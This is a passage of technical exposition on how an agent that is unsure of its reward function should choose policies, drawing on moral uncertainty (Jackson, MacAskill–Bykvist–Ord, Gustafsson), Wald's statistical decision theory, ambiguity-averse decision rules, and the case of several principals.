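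Suppose the agent can either commit to the likelier function or do nothing, which scores 0. Committing gains 1 if that function is correct and loses L if it isn't. If p is the probability that the function is correct, committing has a value of

$$p-(1-p)L,$$

which is above 0 only if p is above L/(1 + L).

| Loss if wrong (L) | Probability needed | Value of committing at 90% confidence |
|---|---|---|
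| 1 | 0.50 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.7 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 20 | 0.95 | −1.1 |
| 100 | 0.99 | −9.1 |

With L = 20 and 90% confidence, committing will probably turn out better than doing nothing, but its expected value is −1.1. In ten such decisions, the agent can expect to gain 1 nine times and lose 20 once. Unlike the check-first policy, committing has a lower expected value than doing nothing.

### A drug that is certainly not the best

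In 1991 the philosopher Frank Jackson described a case in which the right choice is certain not to have the best outcome. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord retell it in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020) with a doctor called Susan. Her patient is equally likely to have condition A or condition C, and she can't find out which. Drug A cures condition A but kills a patient with condition C, and drug C does the opposite. Drug B is a safe but incomplete cure for both. Suppose a complete cure scores 10, the incomplete cure 6 and death −100.

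| | Condition A | Condition C | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 10 | −100 | −45 |
| Drug B | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Drug C | −100 | 10 | −45 |

Susan should give drug B, although she is certain that one of the other drugs would be better for this patient. If she chose between the other drugs using a test that was right with probability q, the expected value would be 10q − 100(1 − q). This is above drug B's value of 6 only if q is above 106/110, or about 96.4%. A test that is right 95% of the time would not be good enough, since following it has an expected value of 4.5.

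Jackson's explanation is that a guide to action has to be "present to the agent's mind" (quoted in Heydari Fard 2018, *Decision-Theoretic Consequentialism and the Desire-Luck Problem*). Susan can't aim at the best result because she doesn't know which drug would produce it. Heydari Fard objects to Jackson's further claim that a person who chooses rationally in this way is free of blame. She gives the example of an office worker who suspects a stranger of stealing her watch because of crime statistics about his race. This objection concerns blame, so accepting it wouldn't make drug A or drug C a better choice.

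In a second version by MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, the doctor's uncertainty is moral. Susan has one vial of medicine and two dying patients, a human called Anne and a chimpanzee called Charlotte. If Anne gets all of it, her welfare will be 50. If Charlotte gets all of it, hers will be 100. If they share it, each will have 49. Susan thinks a chimpanzee's welfare is equally likely to count for nothing or to count as much as a human's.

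| | Chimpanzee welfare counts for nothing | Chimpanzee welfare counts fully | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to Anne | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Split | 49 | 98 | 73.5 |
| All to Charlotte | 0 | 100 | 50 |

Splitting the medicine is slightly wrong on both views, but MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord think it would be reckless to do anything else. Michael Zimmerman has defended the principle that a conscientious person never deliberately does what they believe to be wrong, which seems to forbid splitting the medicine. MacAskill and his coauthors reply that the principle should forbid only choosing an option one believes to be wrong *over an option one believes to be right*. Susan has no belief about which option is right, so the amended principle allows her to split the medicine.

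In a footnote, they imagine that Susan can pay $5 for a letter from her future self explaining what she came to believe after long reflection. On either view, buying the letter and acting on it is worse than simply giving the medicine to the right patient and keeping the $5. They think she should buy it anyway, for much the same reason that Armstrong's agent should check.

### Rules that favour the likelier function

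Some philosophers have nevertheless defended following the more probable view. Under *My Favourite Theory*, a person who is unsure which moral theory is correct should do what the most probable one permits. The equivalent rule for reward functions is to maximise the most probable one. Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman defended a version of My Favourite Theory in 2014, but Gustafsson argued for rejecting it in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* (2022).

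The usual objection to the rule is that it ignores the stakes. In an example Gustafsson discusses, a risky option scores 5 on theory T₁ and 1 on theory T₂, while a safe option scores 4 on both. Suppose T₁ has a probability of 0.6. My Favourite Theory recommends the risky option because T₁ ranks it first. But if the two theories' scores are comparable, the risky option has an expected value of 0.6 · 5 + 0.4 · 1 = 3.4, so the safe option is better, with an expected value of 4.

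The simplest form of the rule also ignores less probable theories when the most probable one ranks the options equally. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord describe a diner, Jane, who would enjoy foie gras and vegetarian risotto equally. The theory she finds most plausible permits both, but another that she takes seriously forbids the foie gras. She has a moral reason to choose the risotto and none to choose the foie gras, yet the simple rule permits either. Gustafsson and Torpman's version fixes this by using less probable theories to break the tie.

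A harder problem is how to count theories. Suppose someone gives a probability of 60% to utilitarianism, which judges acts by the total welfare they produce, and 40% to a rival theory. They follow utilitarianism because it is more probable, but then notice that it has two slightly different forms, each with a probability of 30%. The rival is now the most probable theory, although they have learned nothing against utilitarianism.

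Gustafsson and Torpman proposed treating two theories as one only if the person is certain never to face a choice on which the theories disagree. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord reply that the most probable theory can then have a tiny probability. In their example, a woman gives 2% to utilitarianism and 98% to prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to people who are worse off. She doesn't know how much extra weight is right, so she gives 1% to each of 98 versions of prioritarianism. If she follows the most probable theory, she must follow utilitarianism even when all 98 versions oppose it.

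Gustafsson answers that if these versions belong together, there must be a sensible way to group theories, and My Favourite Theory can use it. Otherwise, he thinks, the objection relies on a different rule, that she should do whatever is most likely to be right, and that rule has its own problems. The counting problem could easily arise with reward functions, because a designer who is unsure of one numerical setting could split a probable function into hundreds of improbable ones.

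Under *My Favourite Option*, an agent chooses the option most likely to be right. With several candidate reward functions, this is the act most likely to score highest on the correct one. The rule avoids the counting problem because splitting a function into versions that agree about the choice doesn't change this probability. But it still ignores the stakes, so Jackson's doctor would follow it by giving one of the potentially fatal drugs. It can also lead to cyclic choices, as in the following example with three equally likely hypotheses about which function is correct.

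| | Hypothesis 1 | Hypothesis 2 | Hypothesis 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act X | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Act Y | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Act Z | 1 | 2 | 3 |

X is better than Y under hypotheses 1 and 3, so if only those two policies are available, X has a two-thirds chance of being best. By the same reasoning, the rule favours Y over Z and Z over X.

Suppose an agent plans to do Z and can give up 0.1 points to switch to Y, then another 0.1 to switch to X, and finally another 0.1 to switch back to Z. If it considers each offer separately, it accepts all three, because each switch has a two-thirds chance of a net gain of at least 0.9 points. It ends up doing Z with 0.3 points less, so keeping Z from the start pointwise dominates this sequence. An agent that maximises expected value would refuse every offer, because all three acts have an expected value of 2 and switching only loses points.

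An agent that looked ahead might refuse the first offer. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord accept that their own account can also rank options in a circle across different choices. In their view, whether someone should then choose a dominated sequence depends on the separate question of whether that person should foresee and plan for the later choices.

### The need for a common scale

A serious reason for ignoring the stakes is that comparing them requires a common scale. Multiplying every score on a reward function by 10 doesn't change how that function ranks policies, even when the policies have uncertain results. But it gives the function ten times as much weight in a policy's expected value. Unless something determines the scale, there is no fact about which policy has the highest expected value.

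In Gustafsson's example, the better option depends on how the two functions' scores are compared. Let k be the number of points on T₁ that one point on T₂ is worth. Compared with the safe option, the risky option gains 1 on T₁ and loses 3k on T₂, so it is better if 0.6 is greater than 0.4 · 3k, that is, if k is below one half. The confidence threshold also depends on how the functions are scaled. If the agent would lose 20 on the less likely function, dividing that function's scores by 10 reduces the loss to 2 and the threshold from 95% to 67%, so being 90% sure would be enough.

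Moral theories usually provide no rate for converting one theory's units of value into another's. Gustafsson mentions total utilitarianism, which adds up everyone's well-being, and average utilitarianism, which divides that total by the number of people. In a population of eight billion, one extra unit of well-being for one person raises the total by 1 and the average by one eight-billionth. If a unit of total well-being counted the same as a unit of average well-being, average utilitarianism would have almost no influence on most choices. Gustafsson thinks any other conversion rate would seem arbitrary.

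Neither of Susan's cases has this problem. In the first, every score measures the same patient's health. In the second, the two moral views agree about the value of Anne's welfare, which provides a common unit. Two reward functions may not have a common unit. If a robot learned one from its owner's choices between meals and another from choices between cleaning jobs, those choices would not show how much a good meal was worth compared with a clean floor.

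### Comparisons that need no common scale

All four kinds of dominance compare a function's scores only with other scores on the same function, so none of them needs an exchange rate. If the agent cannot influence which function is correct, the difference in value between policies A and B is

$$V(A)-V(B)=\sum_R p_R k_R\big(M_R^A-M_R^B\big),$$

where k_R is the positive exchange rate for R and M_R is each policy's matched expectation. If A has matched dominance, every term is positive and A has the higher value at any set of exchange rates. If A leads on one function and B on another, some rates favour A and others favour B.

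| Dominance | Information needed about each function | Higher value at every exchange rate? |
|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed | Order of its scores | Yes |
| Pointwise | Order of its scores | Yes |
| Matched | Relative sizes of the differences between its scores | Yes |
| Expected | Relative sizes of the differences between its scores | No |

Armstrong's check-first policy has matched dominance over doing nothing, so it is the right choice at any exchange rate. Committing to the more likely function lacks this dominance, because it does better than doing nothing on one function and worse on the other.

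Gustafsson's main argument against My Favourite Theory uses matched dominance, which he calls theory-conditional dominance. Suppose a person gives T₁ and T₂ equal probability and is about to read a paper that will raise the probability of one of them to 0.6. If the paper supports T₁, they will face the choice described earlier, between a risky option that scores 5 on T₁ and 1 on T₂ and a safe option that scores 4 on both. If it supports T₂, the risky option will instead score 1 on T₁ and 5 on T₂.

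Under My Favourite Theory, the agent chooses the risky option whichever theory the paper supports. If T₁ is correct, the paper supports T₁ with probability 0.6, so the plan's matched expectation on T₁ is 0.6 · 5 + 0.4 · 1 = 3.4. By symmetry, it is also 3.4 on T₂. Always choosing the safe option gives 4 on each. Following the favourite theory at every step therefore gives a lower expectation on both theories, even though each expectation is calculated assuming that theory is correct.

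Another version avoids the possible oddity of having the available options depend on what the paper says. A coin toss instead determines which theory the risky option favours. That option scores 7 on the favoured theory and 1 on the other, while the safe option scores 6 on both. A follower of My Favourite Theory chooses the risky option only when the coin favours the theory they now find more likely. This plan has a matched expectation of 5.3 on each theory, compared with 6 for always choosing the safe option.

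A defender could say that the person should choose a plan before reading the paper and stick to it. At that stage, neither theory recommends taking the risk in both cases. Gustafsson objects that the person would then be ignoring moral evidence and giving one moment special authority over later ones.

Gustafsson does not extend his argument to plans that are dominated only in expectation. Banning those plans would conflict with maximising expected moral value even if the theories shared a scale, and it would also rule out checking first in Armstrong's example. In Gustafsson's case, the paper raises the probability of the theory it supports to 0.75. One option scores 5 on the supported theory and 1 on the other, while the alternative scores 2 and 6. Choosing the first option whichever theory the paper supports has a fixed-reward expectation of 3 on each theory, while always choosing the alternative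 has 4. But the first option has a matched expectation of 4, and the alternative has 3.

### Maximising expected choiceworthiness

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord use *choiceworthiness* to mean how strongly a theory favours an option. They recommend, when theories share a scale, the option with the highest expected choiceworthiness. This is the option's average choiceworthiness across the theories, weighted by their probabilities. In *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?* (2020), MacAskill and Ord use the name comparativism for the broader view that a person should consider both how probable each theory is and how much is at stake according to it.

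MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord's positive argument is that moral uncertainty should not need a special decision rule. Someone who doesn't know the thousandth digit of π should pay up to 10 cents for a bet that pays $1 if it is 7, even though the digit's value is a necessary truth. They also describe a woman who is unsure whether chickens are persons, and who can't tell whether her doubt is about what chickens experience or about what makes something a person. If the two kinds of doubt called for different rules, she might have to spend a lot of effort classifying her doubt before she could decide what to eat. They leave open whether a rational person should be averse to risk, and say only that the answer should be the same for moral and empirical uncertainty.

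They have three replies to the problem of a common scale:

- Comparisons between theories are often meaningful.
- When they aren't, there is still a principled way to put theories on the same scale.
- Even when a theory only ranks options, without saying how far apart they are, a person should make trade-offs and not simply follow their favourite theory or option.

Gustafsson finds problems with each approach. If we make moral theories comparable by supposing that they all use a universal scale, there could be two versions of utilitarianism that agree about every choice, but one treats everything as twice as important. The usual arguments for utilitarianism don't favour either version, so the probability given to each would be as arbitrary as an exchange rate between theories.

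Another approach is to derive the scale from a person's overall judgements about what to do. If these judgements satisfy certain consistency conditions, they determine how much weight the person gives each theory. Gustafsson objects that many sets of judgements would satisfy the same conditions, so choosing between them would also be arbitrary.

To put theories on the same scale without comparing them directly, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord adjust their scores to have equal variance, a measure of spread. This fails in Gustafsson's example if the calculation covers only the available options. When the paper supports T₁, the options differ by 1 on T₁ and 3 on T₂, so equalising the spreads makes a point on T₂ worth one third of a point on T₁. When the paper supports T₂, a point on T₂ becomes worth three points on T₁. Both adjustments favour the risky option. The Borda rule, which scores options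 by how many others they beat in each theory's ranking, also chooses the risky option both times.

Including every plan available at the start avoids this result, but the right choice then depends on options the person can no longer take. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord instead calculate the variance over all possible options, weighted by the person's original prior over them. Gustafsson doubts that those old probabilities affect what the person ought to do now.

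A fixed exchange rate would avoid the dominated plan, because the risky option is better both times only if k is below one half after a paper that supports T₁ and above 2 after one that supports T₂. Gustafsson concludes that maximising expected moral value may still be the best approach, even if the exchange rate is partly arbitrary, as long as the person keeps the same rate throughout.

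## Which policies survive when there is no single agreed prior?

Even if two reward functions share a scale, the value of a policy depends on how probable each function is, and people may not agree about that. Marinacci (2015) gives a medical example in *Model Uncertainty*. John and Lisa, both 70-year-old smokers, consult five expert sources online about their risk of a heart attack in the next ten years. The estimates run from 25% to 53% for John and from 11% to 27% for Lisa. If insurance were worth buying only when the risk was above 40%, John would get conflicting advice. A designer who asked several colleagues how likely a robot's owner was to want cooking could easily face the same problem.

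Some policies are poor choices under every prior, so the agent can discard them without settling the disagreement. It needs another rule to choose among the rest, and the rules decision theorists have proposed often conflict. The examples below assume that the correct reward function depends only on the state of the world and that all scores are on the same scale.

### Wald's risk function

The statistician Abraham Wald had a similar problem. In his setting, a statistician doesn't know which probability distribution F produces the data, only that it belongs to a given class. A decision rule δ specifies what to observe, when to stop observing and what to decide. Wald (1950), in *Statistical Decision Functions*, evaluates each rule by its risk function,

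$$r(F,\delta)=\text{expected loss from the decision}+\text{expected cost of observing},$$

where both expectations assume that F is the true distribution.

One of Wald's examples compares two ways of deciding whether an unknown mean θ is below zero. The statistician takes nine measurements, normally distributed around θ with variance 1, and checks the sign of either their average or their median. If θ is one third, the average gives the wrong answer about 16% of the time and the median about 21%. The average has a lower risk at every θ where a mistake matters and the same risk elsewhere. He calls such a rule *uniformly better*. A rule is *admissible* if no other rule is uniformly better than it.

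To apply this to reward functions, let each hypothesis be that a particular function R is correct, and let the loss be the negative of the score on R. A policy's risk under that hypothesis is then the negative of its matched expectation on R. The score already accounts for any reward the agent gives up by checking, just as Wald's risk includes the cost of observing.

Wald's theory has no counterpart to a fixed-reward expectation. To construct one, a statistician would have to generate data from one value of θ and judge the answer as though another value were true. For example, a rule that correctly reported a positive mean would be penalized because the mean might have been negative.

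Wald's losses are never negative, and a correct decision has a loss of zero. Under this convention, the loss in Armstrong's example would be the best possible score, 1, minus the actual score. Maximising the correct function would have a loss of 0, doing nothing a loss of 1 and maximising the incorrect function a loss of 3. This subtraction doesn't affect which policies are uniformly better than others, but it can affect worst-case rules.

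A uniformly better policy may tie with the other policy on some reward functions, whereas matched dominance requires a higher score on every function. For example, checking first scores 1 whether R₀ or R₁ is correct. Maximising R₀ without checking scores 1 if R₀ is correct and −2 if R₁ is. Checking first is therefore uniformly better, but it lacks matched dominance because the two policies tie on R₀.

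### Policies that no prior favours

A *Bayes solution* is a rule that minimises the average risk under some prior. Wald wrote that in many problems statisticians cannot assume that a prior exists, and that where one does exist they usually don't know it. He still studied Bayes solutions, largely because they show which rules are worth considering.

A class of rules is *complete* if, for every rule outside the class, some rule inside it is uniformly better. According to the complete class theorem, the Bayes solutions for all possible priors form a complete class. In *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions*, Wald (1947) had already proved a weaker version, in which the rule inside the class need only do at least as well under every hypothesis.

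The theorem requires that the agent can randomise between policies. This is the only condition if there are finitely many hypotheses and finitely many policies to randomise between. For infinite problems, Wald's 1950 version adds technical conditions and covers only policies with bounded risk. Under slightly weaker conditions, the complete class must also include policies that are optimal only in the limit of a sequence of priors.

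Suppose an agent has three policies, A, B and C, with the following matched expectations, and let p be the probability that R₀ is correct.

| Policy | R₀ | R₁ | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 10p |
| B | 0 | 10 | 10(1 − p) |
| C | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Toss a fair coin between A and B | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Neither A nor B dominates C, because each scores lower than C on one of the functions. But whatever p is, either A or B has a value of at least 5, so C is not the best of the three under any prior. The theorem then implies that some policy is uniformly better than C. The coin toss is one such policy. It scores one point more than C on both functions, so it has matched dominance over C.

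Wald's proof explains why a policy that is not optimal for any prior, such as C, always has a better alternative. Each policy can be measured by its lead over C, which is (6, −4) for A, (−4, 6) for B and (0, 0) for C itself. The policy with the best guaranteed lead has a guarantee of at least 0, because the agent could always choose C. Wald shows that this policy is a Bayes solution, meaning that it is optimal for some prior. Since C is not a Bayes solution, the new policy's lead over C cannot be 0 under every hypothesis, so it is better than C under at least one and never worse. In the example, tossing a coin between A and B guarantees a lead of 1 and is optimal at p = ½.

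If C scored 6 on both functions instead of 4, it would be a reasonable compromise. Policy A would beat it only if 10p were above 6, and B only if 10(1 − p) were above 6, so C would be optimal for every p from 0.4 to 0.6. The coin toss, which scores 5 on each function, would no longer beat C.

A Bayes solution is not always admissible. An agent certain that R₀ is correct would be indifferent between A and a policy that scored 10 on R₀ and 3 on R₁, although the second policy is uniformly better. This cannot happen when there are finitely many hypotheses and the prior gives each one a positive probability, because a policy that did better on one hypothesis and no worse on the others would then have a higher expected value.

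*Pearce's lemma*, a result from game theory, extends the argument to agents that can rule out some priors but not settle on one. Suppose there are finitely many policies to randomise between and the set of priors is closed and convex, so it includes its boundary and every average of its members. If a policy is not optimal under any prior in the set, then some single mixture of the others has a higher value under all of them. This mixture has matched dominance when the set contains every possible prior, but may not when the set is smaller. For example, if p is known to be between 0.7 and 0.9, A is worth between 7 and 9 and beats the improved C across this range, although it still scores lower than C on R₁.

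The proof treats the problem as a game in which the agent chooses a mixture of policies and an opponent chooses a prior from the set. Because the policy in question is not optimal under any of these priors, the agent can beat it if the opponent chooses first. Von Neumann's minimax theorem then implies that the agent can also beat it when choosing first, so a single mixture beats the policy under every prior in the set.

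The lemma requires the set of priors to be convex. Suppose one expert puts p at 0.1, another puts it at 0.9, and the agent considers no other priors. The improved C has a value of 6 under both, but B is worth 9 under the first and A is worth 9 under the second, so neither expert would choose C. A mixture of A and B beats C under the first prior only if it chooses A less than three eighths of the time, and under the second only if it chooses A more than five eighths of the time, so no mixture beats C under both. If the agent also considers averages of the two experts' priors, C is optimal at p = ½ and the lemma doesn't apply.

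These results also give a weaker reason for acting than they may seem to. The coin toss dominates the first version of C, but once the coin has selected A, the agent is again comparing A with C, and neither dominates the other. An agent without a prior therefore has to plan to follow the coin's result and then do so.

### Reward functions as part of the model

The agent may also be unsure how its environment works, for example how often its owner's answers are accurate. Marinacci's framework covers both kinds of uncertainty. The agent considers a set of *models*, each of which assigns a probability to every state. Some uncertainty remains within a model, such as how a coin with a known bias will land. The rest is uncertainty about which model is true.

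If the state determines which reward function is correct, this framework doesn't need to treat reward functions separately. The value of a policy π under a model m, written V(π, m), is its usual value, calculated with the probabilities that m gives to the states.

In one of Marinacci's examples, a central bank is unsure how its inflation target affects unemployment. Each of the bank's models combines a probability distribution for random shocks with one description of the economy. To represent reward uncertainty, a model can instead combine probabilities for the environment with one reward function.

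With a prior μ over the models, the agent can average these values:

$$V(\pi)=\sum_m \mu(m)\,V(\pi,m).$$

The policy's value is the same as before, because the agent could first have averaged the models into a single probability for each state. The distinction between uncertainty within a model and uncertainty between models therefore doesn't matter to an agent that maximises value.

Many people care how well the evidence supports a probability. Marinacci compares a coin that someone has flipped many times and found to be fair with a coin that nobody has tested. If the agent thinks every possible bias of the untested coin is equally likely, it should give heads a probability of one half for both coins. Yet people may prefer to bet on the tested coin, because they have much better evidence for its probability.

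The same difference arises with a check. In Armstrong's example, obeying a free check with accuracy q is worth 3q − 2. An agent certain that q is 0.75 and an agent that thinks q is equally likely to be 0.6 or 0.9 both expect to gain 0.25. But the second agent thinks there is an even chance that obeying is worse than doing nothing.

Marinacci assumes that the true model is in the set. If an agent's set omits the correct reward function, considering every model in the set gives the agent no protection, however cautious it is.

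### Four rules for an uncertain check

Suppose R₀ and R₁ each have probability one half in every model, but the accuracy of the check ranges from 0.6 to 0.9 across models. Obeying the check is then worth between −0.2 and 0.7. Doing nothing is worth 0, and maximising either function without checking is worth −½. *Ambiguity and the Bayesian Paradigm* (Gilboa and Marinacci, 2011) surveys theories of choice for beliefs that no single prior can represent. The rules below select different policies in this example.

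*Maxmin expected utility* ranks each policy by its lowest expected value under any prior the agent considers. Obeying could be worth as little as −0.2, so the agent does nothing. Wald's minimax rule similarly minimises the highest risk, and he thought it generally reasonable when no prior was available. He also showed that, under fairly weak conditions, a minimax rule is a Bayes solution for a *least favourable* prior, which makes the lowest achievable risk as high as possible. Here, a prior is least favourable if it puts the check's expected accuracy at two thirds or less, such as certainty that the check is right only 60% of the time. A maxmin agent acts as though it held such a prior, even if it does not.

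A maxmin agent can be too cautious. If the accuracy could be anything from 0.66 to 1, the agent would refuse to obey, even though obeying risks a loss of 0.02 for a possible gain of 1.

*Minimax regret* compares each policy with the best policy under the same model. If the accuracy is 0.6, the best policy is to do nothing, so obeying has a regret of 0.2. If it is 0.9, the best policy is to obey, so doing nothing has a regret of 0.7. The agent obeys because obeying has the smaller maximum regret. If the agent can randomise, it can lower that maximum to below 0.16 by obeying with probability 7/9.

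*E-admissibility* permits any policy that is optimal under at least one prior in the set. Obeying is optimal if the expected accuracy is at least two thirds, and doing nothing is optimal if it is at most two thirds. The agent may therefore do either, but it must not maximise R₀ without checking, because no prior over these models makes that optimal.

The *smooth ambiguity* rule, which Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji introduced in 2005, keeps a prior over models but makes the agent averse to uncertainty about which model is true. The agent applies a function φ to each model's value before averaging. If φ is concave, a fall in value under one model counts for more than an equal rise under another. For an agent that is neutral about risk within each model, the exponential version maximises

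$$-\sum_m \mu(m)\,e^{-\beta V(\pi,m)},$$

where β measures the aversion. Suppose the agent gives equal weight to accuracies of 0.6 and 0.9. With β = 1, obeying scores −½(e^0.2 + e^−0.7), or about −0.86, and doing nothing scores −1, so the agent obeys. With β = 4, obeying scores about −1.14 and the agent does nothing. It switches at a β of about 3.2.

| Rule | Obey the check | Do nothing | Choice |
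|---|---|---|---|
| Maxmin: lowest value | −0.2 | 0 | Do nothing |
| Minimax regret: highest regret | 0.2 | 0.7 | Obey |
| E-admissibility: expected accuracy at which the policy is optimal | At least 2/3 | At most 2/3 | Either |
| Smooth ambiguity, β = 1 | −0.86 | −1 | Obey |
| Smooth ambiguity, β = 4 | −1.14 | −1 | Do nothing |

Marinacci treats φ as a personality trait, which an experimenter could measure with bets on urns of unknown composition and then apply to other decisions. An artificial agent has no φ until a designer chooses one. In this example, the choice between 1 and 4 determines whether the agent uses the check.

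Denti and Pomatto (2022), in *Model and Predictive Uncertainty*, identify conditions on an agent's choices under which the smooth rule describes them. They also examine the special case where the agent believes that enough data would reveal the true model. Data could reveal how accurate a check is, for example, if the robot could compare many of the check's answers with what its owner turned out to want. But data could not reveal which of two reward functions is correct if no observation could tell them apart.

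### Details that change the answer

An agent that maximises value can ignore several details that matter under the other rules, such as whether each reward function belongs to a separate model. In the previous section, an agent was 90% sure of a reward function. Committing to that function gained 1 if it was right and lost 2 if it was wrong, for a value of 0.7. If a random process with known odds picks the function, there is only one model, and a smooth-ambiguity agent with β = 1 commits. If 90% is instead the agent's prior probability for one of two models, committing scores −(0.9e^−1 + 0.1e²), or about −1.07, and doing nothing scores −1, so the agent does nothing.

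Minimax regret is also sensitive to this detail. If each model in the uncertain check example specifies the correct function as well as the accuracy, the best policy under every model is now to maximise that function without checking, for a score of 1. Doing nothing always has a regret of 1, while obeying a check with an accuracy of 0.6 has a regret of 1.2. The agent therefore does nothing, even though its available policies and their scores in each state are the same as before.

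Some rules' choices also depend on where each reward function puts its zero. Adding 10 to every score on R₀ doesn't change how that function ranks policies. The three policies from the earlier table, with C in its original form, then score A (20, 0), B (10, 10) and C (14, 4). A maxmin agent would have picked C before the change, because C guaranteed 4, but now picks B. The smooth rule can change its choice in the same way. Minimax regret and E-admissibility are unaffected because they depend only on differences between policies' scores on the same function.

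A designer who wants to apply maxmin across reward functions therefore needs a reason for where each function's zero is set. One option is to score doing nothing as zero on every function. Another is to use Wald's losses, which are zero for a correct decision under each hypothesis. With those losses, his minimax rule becomes minimax regret.

### Worst cases and the wrong average

Maxmin goes badly wrong if the agent applies it to fixed-reward expectations. With Armstrong's perfect check, the two versions give opposite answers.

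| | R₀ | R₁ | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check first, fixed-reward expectation | −½ | −½ | −½ |
| Do nothing, fixed-reward expectation | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Check first, matched expectation | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Do nothing, matched expectation | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On fixed-reward expectations, a maxmin agent refuses a free check that is always right. On matched expectations, it checks.

Wald's interpretation of a statistical decision as a game between the statistician and Nature helps explain the difference. In his game, Nature chooses a hypothesis, which determines both the losses and the probabilities of the data. In the matched version, if Nature chooses R₀, the check indicates R₀ and the agent maximises it. In the fixed-reward version, Nature chooses which function will score the agent, but the check's answer comes from a separate draw, so it may indicate R₁ when the score will come from R₀. Refusing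 the check is sensible in that game because an answer unrelated to the scoring function is useless, but the agent is not in that situation.

Doing nothing has a fixed-reward expectation of 0 on both reward functions, while the check has −½ on both. Every weighting of the two functions therefore gives the check −½, and all four rules would reject it if they used these numbers. So the mistake is not simply too much pessimism.

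The fixed-reward version also needs a prior. The figure of −½ assumes that R₀ and R₁ are equally likely. If R₀ has probability 0.9, the check-first policy's fixed-reward expectations are 0.7 and −1.7, while its matched expectations are still 1 and 1. An agent with no prior over the reward functions can calculate the matched expectations but not the fixed-reward ones.

If the agent cannot learn anything about which reward function is correct, the two expectations are equal and a worst-case rule can use either. But a robust planning algorithm that takes the worst case over reward functions treats useful checks differently depending on which expectation it calculates.

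### When free information hurts

By Good's theorem, free information never lowers the expected value of the decision for an agent that has one prior and uses the information well. The theorem does not extend to every agent with a set of priors, even if the information is accurate.

Suppose the robot's mop is broken, so it can only cook or do nothing. Under every prior, the owner is equally likely to want a meal or clean floors. Cooking scores 3 if the owner wants a meal and −1 if they want clean floors, so its expected score is 1 and the robot should cook.

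Now the robot can look at a sticker on the kitchen door. The owner uses one colour, red or blue, for cooking days and the other for washing days, but the robot doesn't know which is which. The probability that red means cooking could be anything from 0.1 to 0.9. Whichever colour the robot sees, the probability that the owner wants a meal goes from an agreed one half to anywhere between 0.1 and 0.9, an effect called *dilation*.

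After seeing the sticker, the robot thinks cooking is worth between −0.6 and 2.6. A maxmin agent therefore does nothing, whatever the colour, and gets 0 instead of the 1 it would get without looking. If it foresaw this, it would give up almost a full point to avoid seeing the sticker. Yet seeing the sticker is not harmful under any single prior in the set. For example, an agent certain that red means cooking with probability 0.9 would cook on red and do nothing on blue, for a value of 1.3.

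A minimax-regret agent would still cook, because its maximum regret is 0.6 from cooking and 2.6 from doing nothing. E-admissibility permits either choice after each colour, so the agent can lose the point but doesn't have to. With equal weight on 0.1 and 0.9, a smooth-ambiguity agent would cook without looking whether β is 1 or 4. After looking, it cooks if β = 1 and does nothing if β = 4.

Free information doesn't always hurt a maxmin agent. When the check's accuracy is between 0.6 and 0.9, the agent does nothing, just as it would have without the check. If the accuracy were between 0.7 and 0.9, obeying the check would be worth at least 0.1, so the agent would benefit from it. Looking at the sticker hurts the agent because it had a good policy before looking, and every possible observation makes that policy look too risky.

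An agent can avoid the loss by choosing a complete plan before it looks and then following it. The plan to cook whatever the sticker's colour has a value of 1 under every prior in the set. Looking at the sticker only adds to the plans available, so it cannot lower the best guaranteed value. But after looking, the robot must cook even though reapplying its rule would lead it to do nothing.

Another solution is to enlarge the set of priors until the agent's plans and later choices agree. The enlarged set has to include a prior on which the owner probably wants washing whether the sticker is red or blue. On that prior, washing is probably what the owner wants even when the robot hasn't seen the sticker, although all the original priors put the probability at one half. The robot is now consistent, but it does nothing from the start and loses the point without ever seeing the sticker.

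## Are the reward functions hypotheses about one goal or the interests of several parties?

An agent may have several reward functions because it is unsure which one describes its goal, or because it works for several people who want different things. Both situations can produce the same table of scores but require different policies.

Suppose an executor holds a sealed will that names one of two heirs, Ruth or Simon, and everyone involved considers the two equally likely. If the executor opens the will and carries it out, the named heir scores 1 and the other scores −2, perhaps because that heir has to move out of the family house. If the executor leaves the will sealed, nothing changes and both heirs score 0. These are the scores from Armstrong's check-first example, with an heir in place of each reward function.

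| Carry out the will / leave it sealed | Will names Ruth | Will names Simon | Heir's expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | **1 / 0** | −2 / 0 | −½ / 0 |
| Simon | −2 / 0 | **1 / 0** | −½ / 0 |

Ruth and Simon would both rather leave the will sealed. An executor whose only duty is to follow the will should still open it, because the heir it names will gain 1. A guardian who must look after both heirs should leave it sealed, because one heir would lose more than the other would gain.

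The guardian counts the −2 as a loss to someone whose welfare matters, but the executor does not count it because the executor has no duty to the heir who suffers it.

### The ex ante Pareto principle and Harsanyi's theorem

The guardian's decision follows from the *ex ante Pareto principle*. Under this principle, policy A is better than policy B if everyone expects to do better under A. "Ex ante" means that people judge the policies before they learn how things turn out. When the parties share a prior and each has one reward function, the principle implies that the agent should never choose a policy if another available policy has expected dominance over it.

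In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi used a Pareto principle to argue for utilitarianism. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) states his theorem for an agent that acts for several people, called principals. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy gives every principal a higher expected utility. If the principals share a prior, a Pareto-optimal policy maximises a weighted sum of their utilities, with fixed weights.

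A graph helps to explain why. Plot each policy as a point, with Ruth's expected utility on one axis and Simon's on the other. The agent can choose between policies at random, so the points form a convex region with no dents. If no policy is better for both heirs than a given one, a straight line through its point leaves the whole region on one side. The slope of that line gives a weight w for Ruth and 1 − w for Simon, neither of them negative, for which the policy maximises

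$$wE[U_{\text{Ruth}}]+(1-w)E[U_{\text{Simon}}].$$

Because the heirs share a prior, this equals the expectation of the single utility function wU_Ruth + (1 − w)U_Simon.

Carrying out the will cannot maximise this sum for any w. Its value is

$$w(-\tfrac12)+(1-w)(-\tfrac12)=-\tfrac12,$$

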